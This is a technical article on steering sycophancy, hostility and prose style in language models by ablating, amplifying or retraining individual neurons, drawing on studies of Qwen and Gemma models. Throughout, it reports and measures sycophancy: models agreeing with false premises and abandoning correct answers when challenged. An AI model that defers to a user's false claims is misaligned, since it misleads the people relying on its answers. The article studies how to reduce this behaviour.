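# Steering sycophancy, truculence and prose style in large language models by editing individual neurons

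## What a neuron is in a language model, and what it means to edit one

A large language model is a program that continues text one piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training and which stay fixed while people use the model. Some of these weights make up neurons, units that each produce one number for every piece of text the model handles. A moderate-sized model has several hundred thousand neurons. Researchers have found that switching off, strengthening or retraining a small set of them, in some cases only one, can change how readily a model gives way to a user who is wrong, how hostile it sounds, or what its prose is like.

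Developers usually change a model's behaviour by training it further on examples, which alters most of its weights. *A Few Bad Neurons* (O'Brien, Seto and colleagues, 2026) warns that this can introduce failures unrelated to the behaviour the developers meant to fix. Editing ten neurons leaves all the other weights unchanged, but the effects may still spread because each neuron's output feeds into the rest of the model.

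### From text to the next word

The pieces of text are tokens: whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For each token the model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, usually a few thousand long. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, a running total that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. The stream passes through a stack of layers (Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 36), and each layer makes two additions to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for editing models from the inside, write the two steps in this form:

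x′ = x + attention(x), then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Here x is the vector that enters the layer. Each attention head in the attention block computes how relevant the earlier tokens are to the current one and brings in a mixture of their information, weighted by relevance. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network or FFN) then processes each token's vector separately. The neurons are the MLP's hidden units.

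After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Under greedy decoding the model outputs the token with the highest logit, and under sampling it draws a token at random, with higher logits making a token more likely. Apart from a possible constant, each logit is the dot product of the final vector and a fixed vector for that token, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The difference between two logits is then also a dot product, of the final vector with a fixed direction. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) uses such a difference to measure whether a model is about to go along with a false statement. This "agreement gap" is the logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes" at the first word of the reply.

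Because layers only add to the residual stream, the final vector is a sum of contributions from the starting vector, the heads and the neurons. The difference between two logits splits in the same way, so it makes sense to ask how much a single neuron pushes a reply towards "Yes".

### The gated neuron

In early models of this kind a neuron had one input vector and one output vector. The model took the dot product of the residual stream with the input vector, replaced it with zero if it was negative, and added that multiple of the output vector to the stream. Most current models use a gated design with two input vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting such neurons, write what one neuron adds to the residual stream as

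Swish(g · x) × (u · x) × w

where x is the vector that enters the MLP, g is the neuron's gate vector, u its up-projection vector and w its output vector, which is one column of the down-projection matrix. Training fixes all three. The first two factors are plain numbers, and their product is the neuron's activation on that token. Swish(z) stands for z / (1 + e^(−z)). It stays close to z when z is large and positive, shrinks towards zero when z is large and negative, and never drops below about −0.28.

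The gate therefore works somewhat like a valve. Suppose g · x is 3 and u · x is −2. Swish(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is about −5.7. If g · x is −3 instead, Swish gives about −0.14 and the activation is only about 0.28, even though the up-projection u · x is still −2.

Engineers call this design SwiGLU. *Prox* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted gated form. Llama-3 and Qwen3 use it, according to *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025), while Google's Gemma-2 uses GeGLU, which replaces Swish with a similar curve. Some papers call the up-projection the "in" matrix and the down-projection the "out" matrix, and many call a neuron's output vector its "value vector".

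An old-style neuron could only add its output vector or add nothing, but a gated neuron can also subtract it, because its activation can be large and negative. Gerstner and Schütze give an example from the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open research model. The output vector of neuron 9634 lies close to the direction for the word "again", yet the neuron usually suppressed that word. On a sample of some 20 million tokens, its gate was positive and its up-projection negative 67.7 per cent of the time. The clear cases where it promoted "again", such as after "once", came when both values were negative, which happened 17 per cent of the time. Doubling this neuron's activation would double both effects. This is only one neuron, but it shows that the output vector alone is a poor guide to what amplification will do.

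### Kinds of edit

The simplest edits multiply a neuron's activation or its output vector by a number m. A neuron with activation a and output vector w contributes a × w, so either edit changes the contribution to m × a × w. An experimenter can therefore multiply the activation while the model runs, or multiply one column of the down-projection matrix and save the altered model, and get the same replies. Scaling the neuron's up-projection vector by m also has the same effect, but scaling its gate vector does not, because Swish does not grow in proportion to its input.

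Ablation is the case m = 0. Liu and colleagues ablate neurons by writing zeros into their columns of the down-projection matrix. Setting m above one amplifies the neuron, and values between zero and one weaken it. Zero is not always a neutral value. If a neuron's activation usually sits around −1, setting it to zero shifts it by about +1 on most tokens. Some researchers therefore substitute the neuron's average activation, an option that Zhang and colleagues list alongside zeroing.

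Researchers can also fix the activation at a chosen value, or copy in the neuron's value from a different prompt, which is called patching. Both edits replace the activation the neuron computed from the current context. Amplification has no effect on tokens where the neuron's activation is zero, but a fixed value makes the neuron contribute equally on every token where researchers apply it, whether or not the token is relevant.

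A further method leaves the activation alone and adds the output vector straight to the residual stream. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that catalogues how Qwen3-8B replies when an experimenter pushes its neurons one at a time, uses the rule

h → h + c × w, with c = ± α × r / ‖w‖

in which h is the residual stream after the neuron's layer, ‖w‖ is the length of the output vector, and r is the median length of the residual-stream vectors at that point in the prompt. The strength α starts at 1.25 and comes down in steps to 0.5 if the reply is incoherent. In Qwen3 the MLP's output is the last thing a layer adds, so this amounts to raising the neuron's activation by c. The amount is very large, though. At α = 1 the push from a single neuron is as long as a typical residual-stream vector, which holds everything the model has accumulated up to that layer. A neuron in ordinary use presumably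 never contributes anything close to that, and a reply under such a push is evidence about the direction w more than about the neuron's normal job.

The last kind of edit is to retrain selected weights. During training, an algorithm computes a gradient for every weight, which gives the direction and amount to change that weight to improve the model's score on the training examples. O'Brien and colleagues multiply these gradients by a mask, with a one for each selected weight and a zero for all others, so that only the selected weights change. They also add a penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs. The training examples determine how the weights chosen by the experimenter change. Retraining can alter a neuron's gate and up-projection vectors, which determine when it is active, as well as its output vector.

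Editing weights can be equivalent to editing activations, even when the weight edit looks complicated. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that made a small Qwen model better at mathematics by altering its MLP output matrices. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW and colleagues at UC San Diego, 2026) shows that this edit, which some readers took for a new way of programming networks, is equivalent to pushing the model's activations along one fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the activations.

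### A worked example

A toy model has a residual stream with three entries. One of its neurons has the output vector (1, 0, −1) and an activation of 2 on the current token. The direction for "Yes" minus "No" is (0.5, 0, −0.25). The dot product of the two vectors is 0.5 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.75, so the neuron adds 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 to the gap between "Yes" and "No". The rest of the model contributes −1 to this gap, so without this neuron the answer would be "No".

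| Multiplier on the neuron | Neuron's contribution | Gap ("Yes" minus "No") | Probability of "Yes" if only these two words compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ablation) | 0 | −1 | 27% |
| 1 (no edit) | 1.5 | +0.5 | 62% |
| 2 (doubling) | 3 | +2 | 88% |

Under greedy decoding, the unedited model answers "Yes" and the ablated model answers "No". The answer switches at a multiplier of two thirds, where the gap is zero. Adding the output vector directly with c = 2 would bring the gap to +2, as doubling the activation does. But on a token where the neuron's activation is zero, doubling leaves the gap unchanged, while direct addition still raises it by 1.5.

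The example ignores later layers and normalization. In a real model, heads and neurons in later layers take the altered stream as input and may reinforce or cancel the push. Normalization rescales the vector before each block and again before the logits, so the effect of one contribution depends on the size of the rest. Zhang and colleagues leave normalization out of their equations for simplicity, as much of the field does.

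How much this matters seems to depend on the model and the behaviour. Liu and colleagues, whose method relies on adding up separate contributions, tested 105 pairs of neurons in four models. In Qwen3-4B, when both neurons had a measurable effect, the effect of ablating the pair differed from the sum of the two single effects by about 2 per cent on average. They acknowledge that the test cannot rule out interactions where a behaviour is spread over so many neurons that each one's effect is too small to distinguish from noise. The gap also covers only the first word of a reply, and a reply that opens with "No" can still concede the point later.

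### Steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and polysemantic neurons

Editing neurons is closely related to using a steering vector, which an experimenter adds to the residual stream while the model writes to push it towards a trait. To make a steering vector, the experimenter usually starts with contrast pairs, which are matched prompts or replies where one shows the trait and the other does not. The experimenter records the model's activations on both sets, averages each set and takes the difference between the averages. Persona vectors are steering vectors for character traits. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", whose direction is the neuron's output vector and whose strength is its activation, which the model recomputes for every token.

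How strongly a model is steered can matter as much as the direction. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one steering vector that steers a model for a different task at each of four strengths. Amplifying a neuron also moves the model along a single direction, so the effect of doubling a neuron's activation may not predict the effect of multiplying it by ten.

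A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network trained on the activations of an existing model. It converts each activation vector into a much longer list of features, typically 16 to 128 times as long according to Zhang and colleagues. Nearly all of these features are inactive on any given token, and the SAE approximately reconstructs the original vector from the few that are active. Each feature has its own direction, which an experimenter can scale or add much like a neuron's output vector. Researchers usually have to train a new SAE for each layer.

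SAEs became popular because many neurons looked polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Cammarata, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*). Editing such a neuron could change two behaviours when the experimenter wanted to change one. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) now argue that neurons are easier to interpret than this history suggests.

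### Measuring sycophancy

Sycophancy is unwarranted deference to what the user believes or prefers. Agreeing with a user who is correct isn't sycophantic, so a test has to compare the model's reply either with a known answer or with its reply when the user expresses no view.

The easiest tests to run are forced choices, in which the experimenter offers the model a sycophantic answer and a neutral one and counts how often it prefers the sycophantic one. O'Brien and colleagues do this with questions on language technology, politics and philosophy. A model that picks at random scores 50 per cent, so a score near 50 could mean that the model no longer favours the user's view or that it can no longer tell the two answers apart. They also use Syco-Bench, a set of four tests on which higher scores mean more sycophancy. These measure how often the model sides with the user against a friend, how far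 its stated position shifts with the user's, whether it rates an idea more highly when the idea is the user's own, and how far it accepts delusional statements.

Other tests use a second turn. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), the user challenges the model's first answer, and the sycophancy rate is the share of correct first answers that the model then changes to wrong ones. If a model gets 80 questions right and switches to a wrong answer on 20 of them, its rate is 25 per cent. A model that never revises an answer scores zero, but it would also ignore a user who had spotted a real mistake, so a fair evaluation needs cases in which the user is right.

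Sycophancy may also not be one trait. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates sycophancy about facts from sycophancy about opinions and builds a steering vector for each. In Gemma-3-12B, the two vectors point in similar directions (their cosine similarity is 0.84, where 1 means identical directions), and each works about as well on the other kind of sycophancy as on its own. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the matching vector moved the rate of factual sycophancy over a range of 22 points and the rate of opinion sycophancy over 59, but swapping the vectors shrank those ranges to 11 and 19. An edit that removes a Llama model's sycophancy about opinions may therefore leave much of its sycophancy about facts in place.

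### Measuring truculence and prose style

Truculence is a quarrelsome or hostile manner. No published study appears to measure it under that name, so two related traits have to serve as proxies. One is aggression, which Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) study in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. They used the Perspective API, a classifier that scores passages for toxicity, to sort the texts they used to find relevant neurons. Such a classifier is fast and consistent, but toxicity is broader than truculence. The study's seed examples of aggressive text come from a collection of harmful strings, and a text can be harmful without being quarrelsome.

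The other stand-in is low agreeableness. Agreeableness is one of the Big Five, the broad dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality, and people who score low on it tend to be blunt, suspicious and argumentative. *DPN-LE*, by Zheng, Yang and colleagues, belongs to a line of research that edits neurons to change a model's personality. Researchers can score such a trait by showing the model statements like those in psychologists' questionnaires and asking how well each one describes it. The score reflects the model's description of itself, and a model that rates itself as argumentative may still be civil when a user disagrees with it, so questionnaire scores need checking against conversations.

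Truculence and sycophancy are also not simple opposites, since a model can correct a user firmly and politely, or be rude and still give in.

Prose style is how a text is written, such as whether it is formal, ornate or terse, as distinct from what it asserts. Researchers draw this boundary loosely. One study in Zhang and colleagues' survey counts positive and negative sentiment as styles, though changing praise to complaint also changes the content. Experimenters can train a classifier to tell two styles apart, or measure surface features such as sentence length.

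Many researchers grade open-ended replies with a judge model, a second language model that assesses the output of the first. The *Neuron Persona Library* uses Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic. The judge receives each reply with a description of how the unedited model normally answers, assigns a category and a short description, and rates the reply from 0 to 10 for weirdness and for coherence. According to the site, no human has checked these labels. Coherent output is fluent, on topic and free of repetition, and a strong enough edit to almost any part of a model will make its output incoherent. Tests of any trait therefore need a coherence rating. For example, a model that only repeats one word doesn't flatter anyone, so a test that measured only flattery would count that edit as a success.

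## Scaling ten to twenty neurons in Qwen models to change how they handle false claims

Liu and colleagues looked for the neurons that push small Qwen models towards correcting a user's false claims, such as "London is the capital of France". They then switched those neurons off or doubled their strength. Doubling ten neurons made two models correct false claims more often. Switching off twenty neurons in the smaller model stopped it from abandoning correct answers when a user challenged them, but switching off ten also stopped it from correcting false claims.

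### Scoring neurons with pairs of prompts

Their method, perturbation probing, starts from contrast pairs of prompts, in which the user's premise is false in one and true in the other. The model processes each prompt once, and the researchers record every neuron's activation and the agreement gap ("No" minus "Yes"). The gap should be higher on the false premise, where "No" is the right answer.

Each neuron then gets a signed importance score:

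I = c × Δa

Here Δa is the change in the neuron's activation between the two prompts. The coupling c is the dot product of the neuron's output vector with the "No"-minus-"Yes" direction, so it is how far one unit of activation moves the gap. If c is 0.5 and the activation is 1 on the true premise and 5 on the false one, the score is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the neuron accounts for about two logits of the difference in the gap. A neuron that pushes towards "Yes" can get the same score by being less active on the false premise. Liu and colleagues rank neurons by the absolute value of the score.

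The ranking takes little compute because it needs only two runs of the model per prompt and no gradients. Testing the candidates takes about 150 more runs. However, c measures only a neuron's direct effect on the logits and misses any effect that passes through later layers. In Gemma models, which normalize each block's output as well as its input, ranking by c picked out the wrong neurons in early layers. For these models, the researchers instead raised and lowered each activation slightly and measured how much the gap changed.

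### When a high score reflects a cause

A high score only suggests that a neuron matters, so Liu and colleagues ablated the top neurons for eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B. The method produced 50 high-ranking neurons for each behaviour. Ablating them shrank the gap for sycophancy and refusals but had no effect on the other six, which included language choice, factual recall and recognising maths problems. Even with 200 "language" neurons ablated, the model never answered an English prompt in Chinese. According to Liu and colleagues, such neurons react strongly to the change in the prompt but have very little influence on the output.

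The sycophancy neurons are in the last 16 of the model's 36 layers, and ablating them reduced the agreement gap by 80 per cent. The paper reports this figure for 50 neurons in one table and for 200 in another. A false premise changes both the facts in the prompt and the pressure to agree with a mistaken user. To separate the two, the researchers repeated the search with three kinds of prompt change, and each search found 30 to 35 of the original 50 neurons. They conclude that these neurons respond to both the facts and the pressure.

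They also propose an explanation for why neuron edits work on only some behaviours. Before a developer turns a model into an assistant, it tends to continue whatever premise it is given. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards replies that people rate highly, then teaches it to object. If a few neurons are responsible for most of that objection, ablating them makes the model more likely to continue the premise again.

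This is the opposite of the usual explanation for sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) reviews much earlier work that attributes sycophancy to such training, since people tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. The two accounts may be compatible, because the same training could teach a model both to object to false premises and to apologise when someone challenges it.

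### The FFN/Skip ratio

To predict where neuron edits will work, Liu and colleagues compute a ratio from the same two runs. They divide what the last layer adds to the gap by what the residual stream already carries past that layer. When the ratio is low, earlier parts of the model have largely determined the answer. They recommend editing neurons when the ratio is above 0.3 and adding a direction to the residual stream when it is below 0.2, though they chose these thresholds after seeing the results.

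Across 13 models the ratio explained 81 per cent of the variation in how well ablation worked, but that figure is for refusals. The relationship looks much weaker for sycophancy:

| Model | FFN/Skip ratio | Fall in agreement gap after ablating 200 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.06 | 81% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.62 | 30% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.57 | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.34 | 69% |
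| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.32 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.23 | 69% |

The correlation between the two columns is only about 0.3. Llama-3.2-3B has the second-highest ratio but the smallest fall, and it corrected all 16 test prompts however many neurons the researchers ablated. The ratio also varies within the paper, with Qwen2.5-7B at 1.06 in one comparison and 6.10 in another. Anyone planning to edit sycophancy would still have to run the ablation to find out its effect.

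### Switching neurons off in Qwen3.5-2B

The most detailed results come from Qwen3.5-2B, a small model with 24 layers and about 147,000 neurons. Unedited, it corrected 14 of 16 false premises. The researchers then ablated its top-ranked neurons cumulatively. The count fell to 13 after the first ablation and 9 after the second. It stayed at 9 until the fifth, when it fell to 4, and remained there through the tenth.

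Ablating the first neuron alone changed one answer and ablating the second alone changed two, but ablating both changed five. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons cooperate. It could also be a threshold effect, with the two neurons' contributions simply adding up. Suppose "No" leads "Yes" by 1 and each neuron contributes 0.6 to that lead. Ablating either neuron reduces the lead to 0.4, so the model still answers "No", while ablating both reduces it to −0.2, so the model answers "Yes".

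Five repeats on random halves of the 16 prompts showed the same early drop, but in all five, no corrections remained after the fifth ablation. This is hard to reconcile with the four that remained in the full set. A random half should have contained two of those four on average, so the repeats probably differed from the full run in some setting or in how the researchers counted corrections.

In a larger test, on 200 false-premise prompts from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, ablating ten neurons also cut the correction rate, from 51.5 per cent to zero. The model may still have retained the facts. When a user suggested that the capital of France was London, the ablated model first agreed, then explained that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and that the capital of France is Paris. Liu and colleagues place the switch from agreement to correction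 at around the fifth token of the reply. Scoring replies by their first word would count this one as a plain failure, although a reader would get the right answer along with some confusion.

In the other test, which has two turns, the model answers a factual question correctly, and the user then asks whether it is sure and proposes a wrong answer. The unedited model gave in on 11 of 30 questions. With 20 neurons ablated, it gave in on none. For example, the unedited model apologised for saying that humans have 46 chromosomes and changed its answer to 48, while the ablated model replied that it was absolutely sure of 46.

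Qwen3-4B was harder to change. Ablating 50 neurons reduced capitulation from 60 to 16.7 per cent, but the edited model still hedged, typically by first acknowledging the user's confusion.

### What 0 of 30 can establish

The ablated model capitulated on none of the 30 questions, but its true failure rate may still be above zero. If it capitulates on a share p of such questions, the chance of seeing no capitulation in 30 is (1 − p)^30. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 9.5 per cent, so the result makes higher rates unlikely. A common shortcut divides three by the number of trials, which gives 10 per cent here, the same bound that Liu and colleagues report. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use this "rule of 3" for side effects that no patient in a trial has shown.

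The width of the usual error bar for a percentage is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p), so it shrinks to nothing when the observed rate is zero, as it is here. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that this wrongly suggests certainty and recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. That interval runs from 0 to 11 per cent for the ablated model and from 22 to 55 per cent for the unedited one.

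The improvement is unlikely to be luck, because at the old rate the model would get through 30 questions without giving in only about once in a million tries. But a model that still gave in on one question in 20 would pass the same test about a fifth of the time. The result also applies only to questions and challenges like those in the test. A user who was more persistent, or who offered an argument, might get a different result.

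### Doubling ten neurons

Liu and colleagues also went in the other direction and multiplied the output of ten sycophancy neurons by two.

| Test of false premises | Model | Corrected before | Corrected after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 prompts used to find the neurons | Qwen3-4B | 9 (56%) | 14 (88%) |
| 50 new prompts | Qwen3-4B | 22 (44%) | 36 (72%) |
| 200 TruthfulQA prompts | Qwen3-4B | 98 (49%) | 126 (63%) |
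| 200 TruthfulQA prompts | Qwen3.5-2B | 103 (52%) | 176 (88%) |

For Qwen3-4B, the gain shrinks from 32 points to 28 and then 14 as the tests get larger and less like the prompts used to choose the neurons. The TruthfulQA result is the best guide to how the edit would work elsewhere, and there the edited model still leaves 74 of 200 false claims uncorrected. The 2B model gained far more. Its agreement gap differs by only 2.59 logits between false and true premises, against 13.09 in Qwen3-4B, so a small change may be enough to alter many of its answers. In a sample of 50 full replies from the 2B model, the number of sycophantic ones fell from 16 to 1, which suggests that the edit changed more than the opening word.

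Scaling the neurons by five instead of two made the output less coherent, so the safe range is narrow. The baseline for the 16 prompts is also uncertain, because another table in the paper shows the unedited Qwen3-4B correcting all 16 rather than 9, presumably by a different criterion.

### Second-guessing, or a preference for "Yes"

The same group of neurons must be switched off to fix one kind of sycophancy and turned up to fix another. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the neurons control second-guessing, a readiness to doubt what has been said so far in the conversation. Doubt leads the model to correct a user who opens with a falsehood, but it also leads the model to back down after giving the right answer. On this view, the neurons have no special connection with flattery or pleasing the user, and switching them off makes the model less willing to reconsider anything.

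A simpler explanation for much of the same evidence is that ablating these neurons makes "Yes" more likely in general. This should be expected, because the researchers chose the neurons for their effect on "No" versus "Yes". Such a shift could produce more false agreement when a user asks whether London is the capital of France, and more firmness when a user asks "Are you sure?", where "Yes" is the right reply, without changing the model's tendency to doubt. The ablated 2B model's firm replies did open with "Yes".

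The results on Qwen3-4B count against this as a full explanation. Its capitulation also fell sharply, yet its replies never took the blunt "Yes, I am sure" form. Rewording the challenge so that standing firm requires a "No", for instance by asking "So it's 48, isn't it?", would test the explanation directly. The ablated model should still hold its ground if the neurons control second-guessing, but start to give in if they mainly favour one word over another.

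If doubling these neurons makes a model second-guess itself more, it should also make the model abandon more of its correct answers when challenged. Liu and colleagues report no two-turn test of a model with doubled neurons, so the edit that helps the model correct false claims may also make it capitulate more often.

### Evidence from other studies

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, looked for the same kind of overlap in four other models, including Qwen3-8B. They compared two situations. In one, the model has answered correctly and the user pushes back with no new information. In the other, the model has answered wrongly and receives a note with evidence for the right answer. Their neuron score closely resembles the one in perturbation probing, but it uses a gradient instead of the direct coupling, so it also includes effects that pass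 through later layers.

On TruthfulQA questions, between 32 and 45 of the top 50 neurons were the same for both situations, depending on the model. Two random sets of 50 would almost never share even one. Qwen3-8B had the smallest overlap, 32, which fell to 19 on questions about obscure people and places. The overlap is good evidence that the models use many of the same neurons when they give in to pressure and when they accept evidence. It is weaker evidence for a dedicated second-guessing mechanism, because some neurons may matter to almost any choice between two answers. Comparing the neurons with those for an unrelated task would be more informative than comparing them with random sets.

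Ma and colleagues also tried to use the top 50 neurons to reduce capitulation without harming the acceptance of evidence. In Qwen3-8B, their best neuron-level setting left capitulation unchanged and raised the acceptance of evidence by 1.3 points, or about one question.

Shapira and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by zeroing a tiny set of individual weights that supported sycophancy in open models. Sycophancy fell and general abilities mostly survived, but the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. In tests on commercial models, sycophancy changed little whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer. That is hard to explain if the models agree in order to please someone. Shapira and colleagues instead describe factual sycophancy as a normal process of learning from the conversation in which the model relies too heavily on the user's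 unsupported claims.

The link between capitulation and the correction of wrong answers may depend on how much the model writes. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, added a steering vector to push Qwen3-4B towards keeping its answers, and read off the new answer without letting the model reason first. Capitulation fell from 6.1 per cent to zero, but the correction of wrong answers also fell, from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent. Ablating neurons produces a similar trade-off. Lee also trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to recognise when it would correct a wrong answer. The same classifier helped to predict when the model would abandon a right answer if replies were limited to 96 tokens, but not if they could run to 1,024.

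Perturbation probing selects neurons using a measurement at the first word, where the two behaviours appear from this evidence to be most closely linked. A model with room to reason may be able to separate them, in which case an edit at the first word might do less good and less harm than the short tests suggest.

Lee's figures also show what a model loses by never changing its mind. If a model is right at first on a share a of questions, abandons a share k of those answers when challenged, and repairs a share c of its wrong ones, then a challenge changes its accuracy by

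(1 − a) × c − a × k

With long replies, Qwen3-4B initially answered 66 per cent of questions correctly. After a challenge that contained no information, it abandoned 13.6 per cent of its right answers and corrected 43.2 per cent of its wrong ones. The corrections added 14.7 points to its accuracy and the abandoned answers removed 9.0, for a net gain of 5.7 points. An edit that prevented both kinds of change would eliminate this gain. The test of the ablated 2B model couldn't detect such a loss, because it used only questions that the model had first answered correctly.

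*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing (2025)* suggests that useful agreement may be separable from deference. It finds that agreeing with a user who is wrong and agreeing with one who is right correspond to distinct directions in a model's activations, and that steering can change each without disturbing the other. Those directions combine the outputs of many neurons, so the result doesn't show that scaling ten neurons could do the same.

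### Whether the amplified models also reject true statements

Liu and colleagues do not report testing amplification on true statements. All four rows of results for doubling come from tests with false premises, so a model that answered "No" to everything could score 100 per cent.

We can't tell from the importance score whether doubling a neuron will make the model deny true claims, because the score depends on the difference between two activations and ignores their level. Doubling a neuron raises the gap on every prompt by its coupling times its activation, c × a. The neuron in the earlier example has a coupling of 0.5 and activations of 5 and 1, so doubling it adds 2.5 to the gap on the false premise and 0.5 on the true one. Another neuron with the same coupling and activations of 11 and 7 has the same score of 2, but doubling it adds 5.5 on the false premise and 3.5 on the true one,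 which could be enough to make the model deny something true.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) shows that the worry is realistic, although it tested a steering vector rather than individual neurons. It presented Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both sides of each topic, such as a user who thinks the Earth is flat and one who thinks it is round. Buchan's vector, built to reduce agreement, worked well on matters of taste, where the unedited model had agreed with whatever the user preferred, but it also cut agreement with well-established facts by 20 per cent. Testing only false claims would have missed this, because the unedited model almost never agreed with them.

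The matching test for the ablated models is whether they still accept a correction when the user is right. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) includes such a test, in which the user tentatively suggests the correct answer to each of 1,000 questions that a model got wrong. After retraining against sycophancy, a Qwen model accepted 79.6 per cent of these suggestions. No comparable figure exists for Qwen3.5-2B with the 20 neurons switched off.

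## Retraining three per cent of Gemma's neurons to reduce sycophancy

O'Brien and colleagues retrained a small share of the weights in two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, whereas Liu and colleagues scaled neurons by a fixed factor. The smaller model's rate of sycophantic choices fell from about 90 to 50 per cent on questions about language technology and philosophy, but rose from 50 to 80 per cent on politics. O'Brien and colleagues describe the edit as neuron-level, but the retrained weights appear to belong to entries of the residual stream rather than to individual neurons.

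### Choosing what to retrain

To create examples of sycophantic and honest text, they first took questions from sources such as the forum AskHistorians. They had Gemini, another Google model, answer each question twice, once after a plain prompt and once after a prompt that pushed a false belief. In their example, the user asks which movement the Die Brücke artists belonged to and adds that an expert panel has settled on Impressionism. The sycophantic reply agrees, while the honest one correctly answers Expressionism.

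O'Brien and colleagues then trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of text apart. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each input by a learned weight and adds up the results. The inputs for this probe were features from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma models. The final probe used nine of the 26 layers in the 2B model and eleven of the 42 in the 9B. They describe searching the last 30 per cent of layers, but in both models the layers used start at layer 5, which is earlier than that. Their accuracy figures also conflict. In one passage the probe reaches 93 to 100 per cent and a probe on the raw activations does at least as well, at 100. In another the first probe does better, at 80 per cent against 60.

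SAE features don't exist in Gemma itself, so the researchers used the SAE's decoder to translate the probe's weights back. If v₁ is the probe's weight on the first feature and d₁ is that feature's direction, the scores for a layer are

s = v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + …

With weights of 2 and −1 and directions (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5), this gives s = (2, −1, 0.5). A large entry, positive or negative, marks a position for retraining. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the entries from all the chosen layers together by absolute value and took the largest until they made up 20 per cent of the total absolute score. This selected 3.2 per cent of the entries in the 2B model and 2.8 per cent in the 9B. If the scores followed a bell curve, the top 3.2 per cent would hold only about 10 per cent of the total. The score is therefore somewhat concentrated, but four fifths of it lies in entries that stayed frozen.

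Probes trained on different sets of layers gave nearly the same scores for layer 20, so the ranking seems reproducible. But a probe only identifies which entries predict sycophantic text. Liu and colleagues found through ablation that many neurons correlate with a behaviour without causing it, and O'Brien and colleagues do not report a similar test.

### Training with masked gradients

The training step follows neuron-level fine-tuning, which Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Focus on Neuron*, introduced for tasks such as translation. They retrained a whole Llama-2 model, found the rows of its weight matrices that had changed direction most, and started again from the original model with only those rows free to change. With 9 per cent of the weights free and 20,000 examples, the model scored 28.7 on English-to-Chinese translation, against 22.2 after full retraining. (The score, BLEU,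 measures overlap with a reference translation.)

O'Brien and colleagues use the probe in place of the preliminary training run. With all other gradients masked to zero, they minimize

L = L_model + α × D_KL + β × H(p)

L_model is the cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability) over the tokens of a target reply. A token has a loss of 2.3 if the model gives it a probability of 0.1, and 0.2 if the probability is 0.8. The targets are honest replies to prompts that push a false belief, so lowering L_model trains the model to resist that pressure.

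D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. It is zero when the retrained model makes the same predictions.

H(p) is the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. For two tokens at 50 per cent each it is 0.69, and at 90 and 10 per cent it is 0.33. Training favours confident predictions if β is positive and uncertain ones if it is negative. O'Brien and colleagues do not give the value or sign of β, which matters because a negative β could by itself push the answers to two-choice questions towards an even split.

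The mask may also not freeze the other weights completely. The training algorithm, AdamW, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, even if its gradient is zero. Unless the code exempts them, the masked weights in the same matrices shrink too, though at common settings only by about one part in ten million per step.

### Results in the two models

The comparison includes three other methods. The first repeats the procedure with a probe on raw activations (the "residual probe"). The second uses synthetic data, as Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) did in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. They trained models on claims such as "'this movie is great' is positive sentiment". A fictional user agrees or disagrees with each claim at random, so the user's opinion gives no information about the right answer. The third is supervised pinpoint tuning, which retrains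 selected attention heads. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) developed it in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*.

Lower scores mean less sycophancy in every row except the one for neutral choices. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

| Test | Unedited | SAE probe | Residual probe | Synthetic data | Pinpoint tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
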